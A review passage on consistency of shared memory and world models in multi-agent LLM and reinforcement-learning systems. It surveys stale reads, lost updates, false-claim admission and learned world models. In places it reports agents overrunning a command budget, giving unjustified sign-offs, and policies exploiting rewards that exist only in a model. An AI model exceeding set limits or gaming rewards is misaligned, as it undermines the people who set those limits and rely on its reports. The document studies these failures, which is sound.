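In March 2026, Yu and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet formally defined consistency for the memory of multi-agent systems. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) adapts definitions from database theory. An agent's operation has three phases. In the read phase, the agent copies values from the store. In the generation phase, the language model works out what to write or do. In the write phase, the changes take effect. Database theory assumes that the system protects the values an operation has read until the operation ends, but a language model can take seconds or minutes to generate its answer, and the values are usually unprotected during that time.

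Khan illustrates the danger with a travel-booking system:

1. A flight agent reads "trip date: 14 June" from the shared record.
2. It spends several seconds drafting a booking. Meanwhile the user, through another agent, changes the date to 21 June.
3. The flight agent submits its booking for 14 June.

The shared record correctly shows 21 June, and no component has failed. But the traveller has a ticket for the wrong day, and editing the record will not undo the purchase.

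In the formal definition, an agent i reads an entry at time rᵢ and completes its own write at time wᵢ. Agent i has produced a "stale generation" if another agent j writes a different value to that entry at time wⱼ, where rᵢ < wⱼ < wᵢ. For example, if the flight agent reads the date at second 0, the user changes it at second 3, and the booking goes out at second 8, the booking is a stale generation because 0 < 3 < 8.

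Khan describes four other anomalies:

- A tool disappears between the moment an agent chooses it and the moment the agent calls it.
- An agent builds on another agent's work, which the system later rolls back.
- Two external actions, such as emails, take effect in a different order from the one the agent intended.
- Two copies of a store show different values for the same entry.

Khan tested the detection software with GPT-4o agents, running 100 sessions of each of three workloads. Stale generations occurred in 1% of sessions when a planner and an executor worked in strict sequence. They occurred in 35% when a reporter, a triager and an engineer handled a ticket in overlapping steps, and in 100% when an editor and a reviewer both read a document before either wrote to it. Khan designed the workloads to cover this range, so the rates do not show how common the fault is in ordinary use.

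Six further scenarios followed the published example programs of popular agent frameworks. In one, a planner, an executor and a monitor shared a workspace, and stale generations appeared in 90 of 100 sessions. In the other five, the agents had no shared entries to overwrite, and no stale generations appeared in 500 sessions. Khan also found none in 600 public traces of multi-agent systems, few of which involved reading and rewriting shared state. *Position* (2026) argues that many failures of multi-agent systems are concurrency problems, which arise when agents read and write at the same time. Khan's result does not support that view for the mostly conversational systems behind the 600 traces.

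Many stale generations are also harmless. In one session that the software flagged, the planner had only reworded the task. When Khan reran some decisions with the new value in place of the old one, the share that changed ranged from 0% for an agent that produced its work independently to 100% for one that had to assess what it read.

### What prevention costs

Databases offer two standard remedies. With validation, an agent works freely, and just before it writes, the system checks that the values it read are still current. If they aren't, the system rejects the write and the agent has to start again. With locking, an agent reserves the values before it reads them, and other agents wait or give up.

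Validation would reject the booking for 14 June, and the flight agent would draft another for 21 June. A lock would instead make the user's change wait until the booking had gone through. The operations would then have a clear order, but the traveller would still have a ticket for the 14th.

Validation used about 8% more tokens on one of Khan's three workloads and made no detectable difference on the other two. Locking added little on two workloads, but on the ticket workload it raised costs by 62% with GPT-4o and by 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures make both methods look better than they were, because in the sessions with an editor and a reviewer, validation and locking both discarded the reviewer's change every time. The low cost of those sessions therefore partly reflects less finished work.

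In a second experiment, with 155 paired sessions using GPT-4o mini, each rejected write led to about one extra generation. Token use rises by about 11% if validation rejects one write in ten, and by about 54% if it rejects half. This overhead therefore depends on how often agents' writes conflict, which a designer can reduce by splitting large entries into smaller ones.

A form of validation with less overhead checked only agents that wrote to the store. It missed stale generations in 3% of the ticket sessions. In those sessions, the triager read an old version of the ticket and handed the work on without writing anything, so the system didn't check the triager.

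### Overwritten entries and preserved contradictions

A lost update occurs when two agents read the same entry, both write to it, and the second write silently replaces the first. In *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), four agents wrote to one entry at the same time, and the store kept whichever write came last. Silent overwrites occurred in all 20 trials.

S-Bus is a program that sits between the agents and the store. It logs which entries each agent fetches and rejects an agent's write if any of those entries has changed since. In one example, four agents work on a fault in a web framework, and two of them read that the database is PostgreSQL. A third then switches it to SQLite. Without the check, the first two would write their parts for the wrong database and nobody would get an error message. S-Bus rejects their work, and they redo it. In a larger test, in which agents planned data pipelines, 590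 of 639 writes were based on views that had diverged when the check was off, compared with none of 638 when it was on.

The log has to cover a whole session because agents also rely on what they fetched in earlier steps. On one workload, fetches within a single step accounted for only 26% of the entries that agents referred to.

A shared store can preserve every agent's write and still produce an incoherent document. When each agent wrote its own entry, a language model judge rated the results coherent whether or not the agents had worked from outdated data. When all the agents wrote to one document, the judge found contradictions in 100% of the documents produced with S-Bus, which preserved every contribution, and in 85.6% of those produced when later writes replaced earlier ones. A company wants its store to preserve every valid reservation, but a jointly written report also needs an editor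 to reconcile the contributions.

### Old text in the context

Even when a shared store works perfectly, old copies of its data remain in the agents' contexts. In *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) describe an agent that reads that orders of 100 or more ship free. After someone lowers the threshold to 50, the agent tells a customer with an order of 60 that shipping is not free, because its context still contains the old figure.

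To measure the problem, the researchers asked the agents 40 questions whose answers depended on files. Each agent read a file that contained a false statement, and a program restored the true version immediately afterwards. The table shows how many questions the agents then answered correctly.

| Help for the agent | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | 24 |
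| A notice that the file has changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| No answer until the agent has viewed the change | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Concord, which repairs the old text in the context | 40 | 40 | 40 |

With Concord, the system Liu and colleagues built, agents also used fewer tokens than they did with no help. A notice alone worked much less well, because the agent still had to decide to reread the file. *STALE* (2026) found the same gap in personal assistants, which could recognize that a memory was out of date without acting on the update.

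The perfect scores depend on Concord detecting every change. In this test it monitored the tool that edited the files, so it would have missed a change made another way. Cleaning a store automatically also risks damaging other entries. In *StaleBench* (2026), a language model that removed outdated entries also altered or deleted facts that the new information had not mentioned.

### New facts and old plans

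An agent can have current facts and still follow an outdated plan. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) describes a planner that saves a shipping plan to shared memory, based on a customer's order. When the customer cancels, the memory records the cancellation but keeps the plan, which is still the newest one. Another agent retrieves the plan along with the updated order status and ships the goods anyway.

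Chen and colleagues observed this without staging it. They ran 30 workflows with no checks, and in 15 of them the agent that carried out the plan had the revised requirement but still took the wrong action.

They then ran 30 five-agent workflows and changed a requirement after the planning stage in each. Agents that checked only whether their copy of the requirement was current took the wrong action in all 30. The design partly guaranteed this result, because these agents checked only after they had written their action. In another version, the agent refreshed its facts first and chose the right action in 28 of 30 cases. None of those workflows succeeded either, because an auditing agent with old information undid the correct action.

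Chen and colleagues' own system, PlanFence, links each plan to the versions of the inputs it was based on, and compares them with the current versions before the agent acts. It completed all 30 workflows, as did a conventional central store that kept the same links. S-Bus detected none of 30 outdated inputs when one agent inherited another's plan, because its log covered only what the second agent had fetched. Once it received the versions behind the plan, it detected all 30.

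On an emulated mobile network, PlanFence delayed each action by 143 to 237 milliseconds, however often the inputs changed. Announcing every change to every agent took 52 to 1,196 milliseconds per action, and was faster only when the inputs changed about once per action or less.

### A limit that everyone could see

In all these cases an agent acted on outdated information. Heng's experiment with a shared budget shows that agents can also break a shared rule while looking at current information. Teams of a planner, an executor and a verifier had a limit of 20 commands. They exceeded it in all 5 runs without help and in 4 of 5 runs with the live count in view, but never when the harness refused the 21st command.

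Each command had a reason, and no agent was responsible for the total. Enforcement did not reduce the quality of the work. The average partial-progress score was 0.874 with enforcement and 0.860 without it. It was 0.960 with fixed quotas, but those runs omitted another check, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

A first attempt to limit the teams' commands had failed because the harness counted entries in an internal ledger instead of the commands themselves. Teams issued between 22 and 67 commands against a limit of 20, and the guard did not change how many runs passed. A later check on the verifier's sign-off reduced unjustified sign-offs from 5 of 5 runs to 2 of 5, but the harness reran only the one test that the agents could see.

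Five runs per condition are too few to give reliable rates, but the difference between showing agents a count and enforcing a limit is still large enough to matter for design. A sales agent can misread or ignore "3 units free", so protecting the stock requires a reservation method that can refuse requests.

### A change that someone undid

Heng also tested agents in a simulated telephone company, where an assistant controls the customer's account and a simulated customer controls the phone. In three tasks, the experiment reversed the assistant's change to the account without telling it. Assistants with no safeguards scored 0.00 because they believed the job was done. Ordinary checks, which tested each action against the company's rules at the moment of the call, raised the score only to 0.07. The third version of the harness recorded the intended result of each change and kept checking that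 it held. When a result disappeared, the harness sent the assistant one notice. The assistant redid the change in all 15 runs and scored 1.00.

The agents in this case needed information more than enforcement. They had no reason to check the account again, but they repaired it unprompted once they knew what had happened. The budget teams already had the information, but nothing stopped them from breaking the rule. Giving agents a shared store to read solves neither problem, because the store does not alert them to changes or block actions that break a rule.

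The same study included two tasks in which a fact changed after the assistant read it but before the assistant acted. Ordinary checks allowed the outdated action in 10 of 10 runs because it broke no current rule, while Heng's harness blocked it every time. Both versions still scored 1.00 because the benchmark's grader does not check for this fault, so benchmarks of this kind can rate an unsafe design as highly as a safe one.

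Conventional tools often did just as well. In seven other telephone tasks, the change broke a rule that an ordinary check could test. Assistants without safeguards violated it in 14 of 34 runs. With either the ordinary check or the full harness there were no violations, and both scored 0.86. Heng found similar ties in two tests without language models:

- In eight simulated data pipelines, a source received a new version number after planning. A standard dependency tracker and the harness both caught all eight cases.
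- In 86 versions of a jet design problem, separate programs for structure, aerodynamics and propulsion had to agree on shared values. A classical iterative solver and the harness both reached agreement every time, with the same amount of work.

Khan also ran the S-Bus workload on PostgreSQL and Redis, two ordinary data stores, with equivalent checks. None of the three systems allowed a conflicting write. A database transaction may therefore be enough for a company's stock record, provided that its agents cannot bypass it.

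### False entries in a common store

An entry can pass a check and still be false, and a shared store then makes it available to every agent. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how this happens in teams of six agents over six rounds. Some agents received true information and others received false information, and any of them could propose entries. A policy decided which proposals entered the store. Afterwards, a separate agent, the consumer, answered a question using only the store.

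When the store contained a false claim and nothing contradicting it, the consumer repeated the claim in 97% to 99% of cases, roughly as expected, since it had no other source to consult. It was harder to predict how well the policies would keep false claims out. The table gives the range across four models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 5.

| A claim enters the store if | False claims admitted | True claims admitted |
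|---|---|---|
| At least one cited source supports it and none contradicts it | 11–100% | 10–96% |
| A language model approves it | 33–100% | 32–100% |
| Two independent sources support it | 12–31% | 5–13% |
| A recent, authoritative source supports it and none contradicts it | 12–16% | 13–48% |

The language models used as judges were poor at telling true claims from false ones. When they rejected many false claims, they also rejected about as large a share of the true ones. Requiring two independent sources was worse, since it excluded a larger share of true claims than of false ones. The rule about authoritative sources worked best, with the consumer giving the false answer in only 6% to 9% of cases. But the rule relies on how sources are labelled, so it no longer offered protection when an agent reworded a false claim and labelled its source authoritative.

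Rejecting most copies of a falsehood may also achieve very little. With Llama agents, the rule that required only one supporting source and no contradiction kept out 89% of the false proposals. Yet a false claim was available to the consumer in almost as many of its readings as when the store accepted everything, because one surviving copy was enough. Mem0, a widely used memory system that merges duplicates, removed many repeated entries, but about as many stores still contained a false claim.

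Li and colleagues tested one reader at a time, so they measured how reliably a reader passes on a false entry and how many readings it could affect. They did not count how many members of a working team changed their actions because of it.

Other evidence in the store can limit the damage. *MemDoctor* (2026) distorted single records in the memory of one agent that worked with text and images. This raised the rate of wrong answers by 68 percentage points when nothing else in memory was relevant to the question, but by only 10 when other records or images still supported the right answer. This is a reason to keep competing observations side by side, as Hearsay-II did. If a store holds only one value for each fact, as in the ontology that Mantsivoda and Gavrilina propose, a wrong count of 10 replaces the correct count of 6, and later readers have nothing to compare it with.

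## Experiments with learned world models

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Several agents can share a neural network that has learned how their world behaves. This network is a shared world model, but it is not explicit, because its state is a list of numbers instead of readable entries. Experiments with these networks therefore provide evidence about consistency between agents but not about traceability.

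### Learning from predicted experience

*Building Better Multi-Agent Systems* (Cavolowsky, 2025) divides a world model into three parts. An encoder turns observations into a compact state, a transition model predicts how that state will change, and a decoder turns predicted states into observations or rewards.

DreamerV3, a single-agent system that many multi-agent designs extend, repeats three steps:

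1. It updates a running summary of the past from the previous state and action: hₜ = seq(mₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).
2. It adds a second component, zₜ, for whatever is new. If there is a real observation oₜ, the encoder supplies zₜ from hₜ and oₜ. Otherwise, a predictor guesses zₜ from hₜ alone.
3. It joins the two into the state mₜ = [hₜ, zₜ], from which decoders predict the observation, the reward and whether the episode continues.

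Training reduces the decoders' errors and brings the predictor's output closer to the encoder's. The system can then generate long sequences of states and rewards without using the real environment, and it trains its policy (the part that chooses actions) on those sequences, so it needs fewer real trials. But *MA-JEPA* (Kaplowitz, Obahor and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) points out that errors accumulate as the model predicts further ahead, and that a policy may learn to exploit rewards that exist only in the model.

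### Training together, acting alone

Most multi-agent versions use centralized training with decentralized execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the software can use every agent's observations and actions. Afterwards, each agent chooses its actions from its own history alone, as in a Dec-POMDP. A typical system also trains a critic, which estimates future reward from all the agents' information. The agents don't need the critic to act, so designers can leave it out of the finished system.

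The world model can also be central or local. According to *Decentralized Transformers with Centralized Aggregation Are Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent World Models*, a central model scales poorly with the number of agents. With a local model, the environment's rules seem to keep changing because the other agents are learning too.

Agents can also share a model without sharing a state. In *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), all agents use the same network, which predicts each agent's future from that agent's information alone. Two sales agents using this network would agree that reserving 7 of 10 units leaves 3, but could still disagree about whether 10 or 3 units are free now.

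### Rewards that depend on the other player

Holeček and Lisý (2026) argue in *NashDreamer* that learning a sound world model for a competitive game requires centralized training. They tested this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any win or loss involving scissors counts double. The table shows the first player's reward, and the second player receives the negative of that.

| First player's move | Second plays rock | Second plays paper | Second plays scissors |
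|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | +2 | 0 |

A model that receives both players' moves has nine cases to learn, each with one correct reward. If it receives only the first player's move, it has three cases, and none has a single correct reward. Rock, for example, can earn 0, −1 or +2, depending on the second player's move.

Such a model can at best predict an average. Against an opponent who chooses uniformly at random, rock earns an average of (0 − 1 + 2)/3 = 1/3. Against one who plays paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each, it earns 0 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0. More data about rock alone cannot determine which average is right, because that depends on how the opponent plays. The model has learned how the game works against one particular opponent, which Holeček and Lisý call "policy-physics entanglement".

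Researchers trained a centralized model and one that received only a single player's actions and observations. Both models used the same architecture, training objective and optimizer, and each was trained in 10 runs of 1,000 steps.

| What the model predicts | Centralized model's error | Error with one player's data |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the game has ended | Zero within 100 steps | Zero within 100 steps |
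| Legal moves | Zero within 100 steps | Zero within 100 steps |
| Observations | Zero after about 200 steps | Zero after about 600 steps |
| Reward | Falls to zero | Rises to about 1.0 |

If both players choose at random, the average absolute reward in this game is 10/9, or about 1.1. An error of 1.0 is therefore nearly as large as the rewards.

Holeček and Lisý chose a tiny game to isolate the effect, and an opponent in such a game has a strong incentive to change its behaviour. If a partner behaved consistently, the average would stay roughly right. But the underlying problem also occurs in cooperation. In a team battle, an example from Kaplowitz and colleagues, an enemy's survival depends on which target the whole team attacks.

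Changes in other agents' behavior could also affect the regularities that Mantsivoda and Gavrilina want to store in their model's upper layer. Suppose a sales agent's own log shows that 60% of its promises of 7 units succeed. That rate depends partly on how much a colleague promises, so it will change if the colleague gets larger customers. A program that learns from both agents' reservations can separate the effects of each agent's promises. It needs their combined records for training, but the agents do not have to share beliefs while they work.

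### Latent state drift

Centralized training can leave an agent dependent on information it will not have when it acts separately. *From Pixels to Cooperation* (Akin, Sethi et al., 2025) describes a task in which two agents must reach a beacon in a maze. One can see the walls but not the beacon, and the other is blind but can hear the beacon. During training, a shared state combines what both perceive, so the sighted agent's policy learns to act on a state that includes the beacon's direction. Once the agents act separately, each updates its own copy of the state using only its own observations, and the sighted agent's copy loses track of the beacon.

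Akin and colleagues call this gap "latent state drift" ("latent" because the state is internal to the network). The agents' copies can also drift apart from each other, which is divergence in the usual sense. Akin and colleagues propose training the shared state to reconstruct every agent's observations and giving each agent a local version of the update rule. These remedies may help if one agent's observations contain clues about the other's, but they cannot help the sighted agent locate the beacon if nothing it sees depends on the beacon's position.

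NashDreamer avoids the gap by never giving the central state to a policy. Each player has a separate network that summarizes only that player's actions and observations. In predicted games, the central model generates both players' observations, and each player's network processes only that player's observations. Policies therefore receive the same kind of input in training and in play.

Using one central model also helps keep the predicted observations compatible. If each player in a game of Battleship had a separate model, one might predict a hit and the other a miss for the same shot. *GAWM* (2025) likewise aims for global consistency in the training data that its model generates.

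### A joint predictor over local states

MA-JEPA also keeps a local state for each agent, and it uses a joint predictor to account for their interactions during training:

1. Each agent chooses an action from its local state.
2. The joint predictor takes all the local states and actions, and predicts a compact code for each agent's next observation.
3. Each agent's local model combines its code with the agent's own history to form the next local state.

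When acting in the real environment, each agent encodes its own observation instead of using the predicted code, and the agents exchange no information. The rest of the update stays the same, so the policy uses local states throughout.

Kaplowitz and colleagues tested the system on eight battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, in which a separate agent with a limited view controls each unit. They compared it with DMAWM, another system with a shared world model, and with MAPPO, a centrally trained method without a world model. All three had 100,000 to 400,000 steps of real experience, depending on the battle.

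| Share of battles won | MA-JEPA | DMAWM | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the eight tasks | 84% | 86% | 34% |
| "Corridor", the hardest task | 66% | 50% | 0% |
| A task that requires repeated hit-and-run attacks | 74% | 96% | 0% |

MA-JEPA had or tied for the highest average win rate on four of the eight tasks. Kaplowitz and colleagues suspect it struggled with hit-and-run attacks because its predicted sequences were too short to cover the whole manoeuvre. They used at most three runs per task, and DMAWM's results on Corridor had a standard deviation of 45 percentage points, so its lower average there may be due to chance.

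The comparison shows that agents can act well from local states after joint training. How much the joint predictor contributed is unclear from these results because no version gave each agent a fully independent world model. MAPPO also trained centrally, so its low scores are mainly due to its lack of a world model when real experience is scarce.

*Learning Disentangled Multi-Agent World Model for Decentralized Control*, which introduced DMAWM, warns that combining agents' information often creates spurious correlations between their states. For example, if two units nearly always attack together during training, the model may use one unit's state to predict that the other is attacking, even when the other unit has retreated.

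### Aligning local models through messages

Agents can also train separate world models and align them by exchanging messages. In *Decentralized Collective World Model for Emergent Communication and Coordination* (Nomura, Aoki and colleagues, 2025), two agents jointly moved a point along a star-shaped curve. One agent saw the point's horizontal position exactly and its vertical position only coarsely, and the other had the reverse. Each controlled movement along one diagonal.

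At every step, each agent's model produced a message of two numbers. Training made the agents' messages similar for the same moment and different for different moments. Each agent then used either its own recent messages or its partner's, whichever better explained its own past observations. This gives some protection against bad messages, but it cannot catch errors about things that never affect what the agent sees.

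Nomura and colleagues compared these agents with a connected pair, whose messages came from both agents' internal states, and with an independent pair that shared nothing. When every agent saw the point's exact position, all three did about equally well. With coarser vision, the connected pair coordinated best, followed by the pair with learned messages and then the independent pair. The learned-message pair's advantage over the independent pair grew as each agent saw less. In a separate test, turning off the exchange clearly hurt the agents only when each could not see one direction.

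The learned messages nevertheless matched the point's actual path better than the connected pair's messages did. Nomura and colleagues conclude that denying agents access to each other's internal states encourages more meaningful messages. However, the connected pair also trained without the term that made messages for the same moment more similar, which may explain the difference. The agents learned only by imitating expert demonstrations, which may be why better messages did not produce better coordination.

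*Dreamer-CPC* (Takayama, Yoshida and Taniguchi, 2026) used a related method in which agents learned from reward. In the game Observer, one agent sees which of 16 squares contains a reward but cannot move, while the other can move but cannot see the reward. In CatchApple, one agent watches an object fall until it disappears from view, and the other must be in the right column to catch it. Only the moving agent earns rewards. The other learns what messages to send by learning to predict its world.

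| Average score | Observations shared | Learned messages | No messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | 53.6 | 39.9 | 0.5 |
| CatchApple | 38.2 | 28.5 | 5.9 |

Learned messages of four symbols, each with five possible values, closed 74% of the score gap between not communicating and sharing observations in Observer, and 70% in CatchApple. When the agents had one symbol with 20 possible values, the score in Observer fell to 19.7. Twenty values are enough to name 16 squares, so the difficulty was learning a good code. In these small tasks, sharing observations worked better than either code.

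### Two views of one street

Video generators offer another way to test whether several views depict one world. *ShareVerse* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates what two cars' cameras would show as they drive along chosen routes. At intervals inside the network, a common layer exchanges information between the two cars' video features. The researchers trained the model on 55,000 pairs of clips from a driving simulator.

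In one example, they kept one car's route fixed and changed the other's, and the second car appeared in the appropriate places in the first car's view. Compared with the simulator's frames, the generated frames had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 20.76 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 9% of the full brightness range. They gave no score for a rival system or for two independent generators.

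This measure is also indirect. Two videos that showed the same invented building where the simulator had a park would score badly despite being consistent with each other. A more direct test would compare the two videos, for example by checking whether both put the same building on the same corner.

### An impossible deal

An error in a central model can also affect every agent that trains in it. Holeček and Lisý found this with Leduc Poker, where each player gets one private card from a deck of six, so there are 6 × 5 = 30 possible deals. With the default settings, the model did not learn to distinguish the deals, and policies trained in it did worse than policies trained without a world model.

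The training objective was partly at fault because it penalizes a state for containing information the predictor could not predict, such as a random card. A model can therefore lower its loss by ignoring the card. Holeček and Lisý constructed a game with 101 equally likely starting events, in which an accurate model has a loss of 5.08 and a model that ignores the event has a loss of at most 0.94.

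In Leduc, the default model assigned 43% of its predicted probability for random events to impossible outcomes. Adjusting the settings reduced this to 7%, but the model still sometimes dealt the same card to both players.

Holeček and Lisý had to decode the model's predictions and compare them with the real game, whose rules they already had, to find these errors. In an explicit world model, a designer could declare that no card may be in two hands, and the platform would reject any deal that broke this rule. A designer can't attach such a rule to a learned state because it has no entries for individual cards. Cavolowsky lists limited interpretability and difficulty of validation among the weaknesses of learned models. The messages between agents can be just as opaque. Takayama and colleagues measured how much their agents' messages improved the score, but did not analyse what information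 the messages carried.

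## Reports from systems in use

Reports from working systems can show that a fault exists, or that a design works well enough for people to use it. But they seldom show how common a fault is, because developers write up the striking cases and don't count uneventful runs. They are also weak evidence about causes, since a team that changes how its agents share information has often changed its models, prompts and tools in the same few months. Ontobox's clinic and farms show only that such a design can run. Some other systems are better documented, but their developers rarely compared them with an alternative.

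### A shared world model for an AI scientist

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe an "AI scientist" from the company Edison Scientific. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a research goal, and it works for up to 12 hours in repeated cycles:

1. It runs up to ten tasks, each by a data-analysis agent or a literature-search agent.
2. It adds summaries of the results to a structured world model.
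3. It queries the world model to choose the tasks for the next cycle.

An average Kosmos run includes 166 data-analysis tasks and 36 literature tasks, in which the agents execute 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers. Kosmos then writes three or four reports that link each statement to the paper or code that supports it.

Mitchener and colleagues call the world model the core advance in Kosmos, because it lets about 200 agent runs pursue one goal coherently. Their earlier system, Robin, also alternated between literature search and data analysis, but its agents shared little context. Kosmos writes 9.8 times as much code as Robin, though more code does not necessarily mean better science. They did not run Kosmos without the world model, so the difference could also come from other changes to the system.

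Scientists audited 102 statements from three Kosmos reports by repeating the analysis themselves or searching the literature, without seeing Kosmos's code or citations. The counts below are the only ones that fit the published percentages.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Based on data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Based on the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines results | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
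| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

A shared model should matter most for statements that combine results, but these were the least accurate. There were only 19 of them, so the true share of accurate statements could plausibly lie anywhere between about 36% and 77%. Mitchener and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to Kosmos's tendency to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. This is an error of interpretation, which a shared store of findings does not correct.

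A further limit, also seen in Heng's experiments, is that sharing cannot supply a fact that no agent has seen. In one run, Kosmos analysed brain chemistry in mice whose bodies had cooled, and found signs that their cells were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. This finding closely matched an unpublished analysis by human researchers. Kosmos also ruled out the possibility that the cells were making more nucleotides from scratch. But the dataset recorded only the amount of each substance, not the rate at which cells produced it, so no agent had the information needed to settle the question.

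Before another run, the researchers told Kosmos to trust a summary table over its own calculation of the fill factor, a measure of a solar cell's quality, unless it could identify and justify the cause of any difference. They did this because Kosmos had previously miscalculated the fill factor from raw measurements.

The evidence on coherence over long runs is mixed. In seven evaluations, academic groups estimated that a 20-cycle Kosmos run did work equivalent to about six months of their own research time on average, roughly twice their estimate for the first five cycles. The later cycles therefore still added work, though less per cycle than the early ones. But in a 35-cycle study of Alzheimer's disease, the researchers found that the report after cycle 8 had a more cohesive narrative than the one after cycle 35. They rewrote the titles and summaries from cycle 8 by hand and had Kosmos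 produce the final report from those.

### One writer, many advisers

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, at first advised developers against dividing work among agents. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines a main agent that has to copy the mobile game Flappy Bird. It asks one sub-agent for a moving background and another for a bird. The first misunderstands and builds scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros, and the second builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. Giving both sub-agents the full history of the task would prevent the misunderstanding, but the bird and the background could still clash in style because neither sub-agent can see what the other is doing.

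Yan drew two principles from this. Agents should share their full histories, not just single messages, and developers should remember that every action carries unstated decisions. Yan therefore considered a single agent with one continuous context the safest design. For tasks too long for one context, Yan suggested using a second model to compress the history into its main events and decisions. The essay includes no measurements, but the ParallACT experiments later showed much the same pattern.

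Ten months later, *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reported that Cognition was using several agents together, usually with only one making changes. The two essays describe four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Where the state lived | What went wrong | What Cognition did |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large model describes an edit and a small one applies it | The large model's context, passed on as a written explanation | The small model misread slight ambiguities | Mostly let one model decide on the edit and make it |
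| A coder and a reviewer | Separate contexts, with the reviewer starting from the changed code | The reviewer did not know the user's instructions, so its comments could cause endless or unwanted work | Had the coder filter the comments |
| A main model consults a stronger one | The main model's context | The main model did not know when to ask or what to pass on, and the adviser speculated about files it had not seen | Passed on a full copy of the context and had the adviser request missing information |
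| A manager with child agents | Each agent's own context, with messages through a common server | Managers wrongly assumed that the children shared their state, and the children did not pass on discoveries | Worked on each problem separately, without fully solving them |

The manager has a false belief about what the child believes. It gives instructions as if the child had read something that only the manager has read. Yan lists a related problem as unsolved: how one child can report a discovery that should change what its siblings do. A blackboard would give the child somewhere to post the discovery, but the harness would still have to alert the siblings to it.

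The reviewer is an exception to the advice to share as much as possible. According to Yan, it worked best when it shared no context with the coder beforehand. Yan suggests that this is because models make worse decisions when their context is very long, and because a reviewer that has not read the user's instructions can question a mistake in them. This fits the theory that separate judges are useful when their errors are partly independent, even though both agents may run on the same model. Yan reports that the reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin proposes, and that about 58% of them are severe. But Yan gives no bug counts for a reviewer that shared the coder's context, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

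It is also unclear how much of Cognition's success comes from having a single writer. Yan reports that models had meanwhile become much better at using tools and summarizing their work for others, and the same arrangement failed or succeeded depending on the model. SWE-1.5, a small model, was too weak to know when it needed advice, whereas Claude and GPT models consulted one another productively on the hardest problems. Cognition also sells these products, which gives it a reason to publicize the arrangements that work.

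Anthropic published an account of its multi-agent research system the day after Yan's first essay. According to Yan, Anthropic reached a similar conclusion, that read-only agents were the best place to start. Search agents can miss things or duplicate each other's work, but they do not overwrite anything.

Well-known demonstrations have since used large numbers of agents to build a C compiler of 100,000 lines and a web browser of 200,000 lines. Yan points out that such projects have simple, checkable criteria for success, which most software lacks. Agents with conflicting beliefs about a compiler's code can test whether it translates a program correctly instead of debating. Many product decisions have no such test, so agents that disagree about how a customer wants a page to look need some other common reference, such as a written decision.

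### A lost update in released software

Lost updates also occur outside laboratory workloads. An open report in Deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, described such a silent overwrite. Khan reproduced it using the project's own regression test, a test that developers keep to make sure an old bug does not return.

Khan also analysed the fix with a scale of consistency levels. Level 0 gives no protection against Khan's anomalies, level 1 rules out stale generations, and the later levels deal with the other anomalies. A machine-checked proof shows that the fix raises the program from level 0 to level 1.

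Khan found a second fault in LangGraph, a popular framework for connecting agents and tools. The component that runs tools could let the tools' effects happen out of order. Khan fixed this by adding a program that commits the effects in the right order.

These two cases show that widely used agent software can have concurrency faults, but not how many users lost data or received messages in the wrong order. Khan constructed the travel-booking example and says that finding traces of such failures in production is an open research question.

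### What failure counts include

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), the best-known attempt to count the failures of multi-agent systems. MAST lists 14 kinds of failure, identified from 150 traces (records of runs). Expert annotators agreed closely when classifying failures, with a kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The accompanying dataset contains more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven frameworks.

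*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares of the three main categories, based on more than 200 traces:

| Category | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Specification, or system design | 41.77% |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.94% |
| Checking of results | 21.30% |

The middle figure is not the share of failures caused by diverging beliefs. Its category also includes conversations that restart unexpectedly, and it excludes the loss of conversation history, which the taxonomy puts under system design even though an agent that loses part of the history may well act on outdated beliefs. The categories describe what an annotator can see in a trace, and the same visible failure can have several causes. For example, an agent that ignores another agent's change may have disregarded the message or read the shared state before the change arrived.

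Khan writes in the S-Bus paper that Cemri and colleagues attribute 23–31% of failures in LangGraph to "consistency errors". None of MAST's three main categories has that name or a share in that range, and Khan doesn't explain which kinds of failure the figure combines. In the paper on concurrency anomalies, Khan seems to contradict the figure by saying that such failures are largely absent from taxonomies like MAST, which record mistakes in reasoning and coordination. Khan also describes the S-Bus paper's test of silent overwrites as a replication of the figure, but that test made the agents write at the same time, so it cannot confirm how often they do so in practice. The figure is therefore not reliable evidence of how often shared state causes failures.

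Other collections of failures reflect what the people compiling them were looking for. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a list of 63 production incidents, including runaway loops and exhausted budgets. It also cites studies of databases used by agents, which report write conflicts, stale reads and agents competing for locks. People who study databases are more likely to notice stale reads than those who read conversations.

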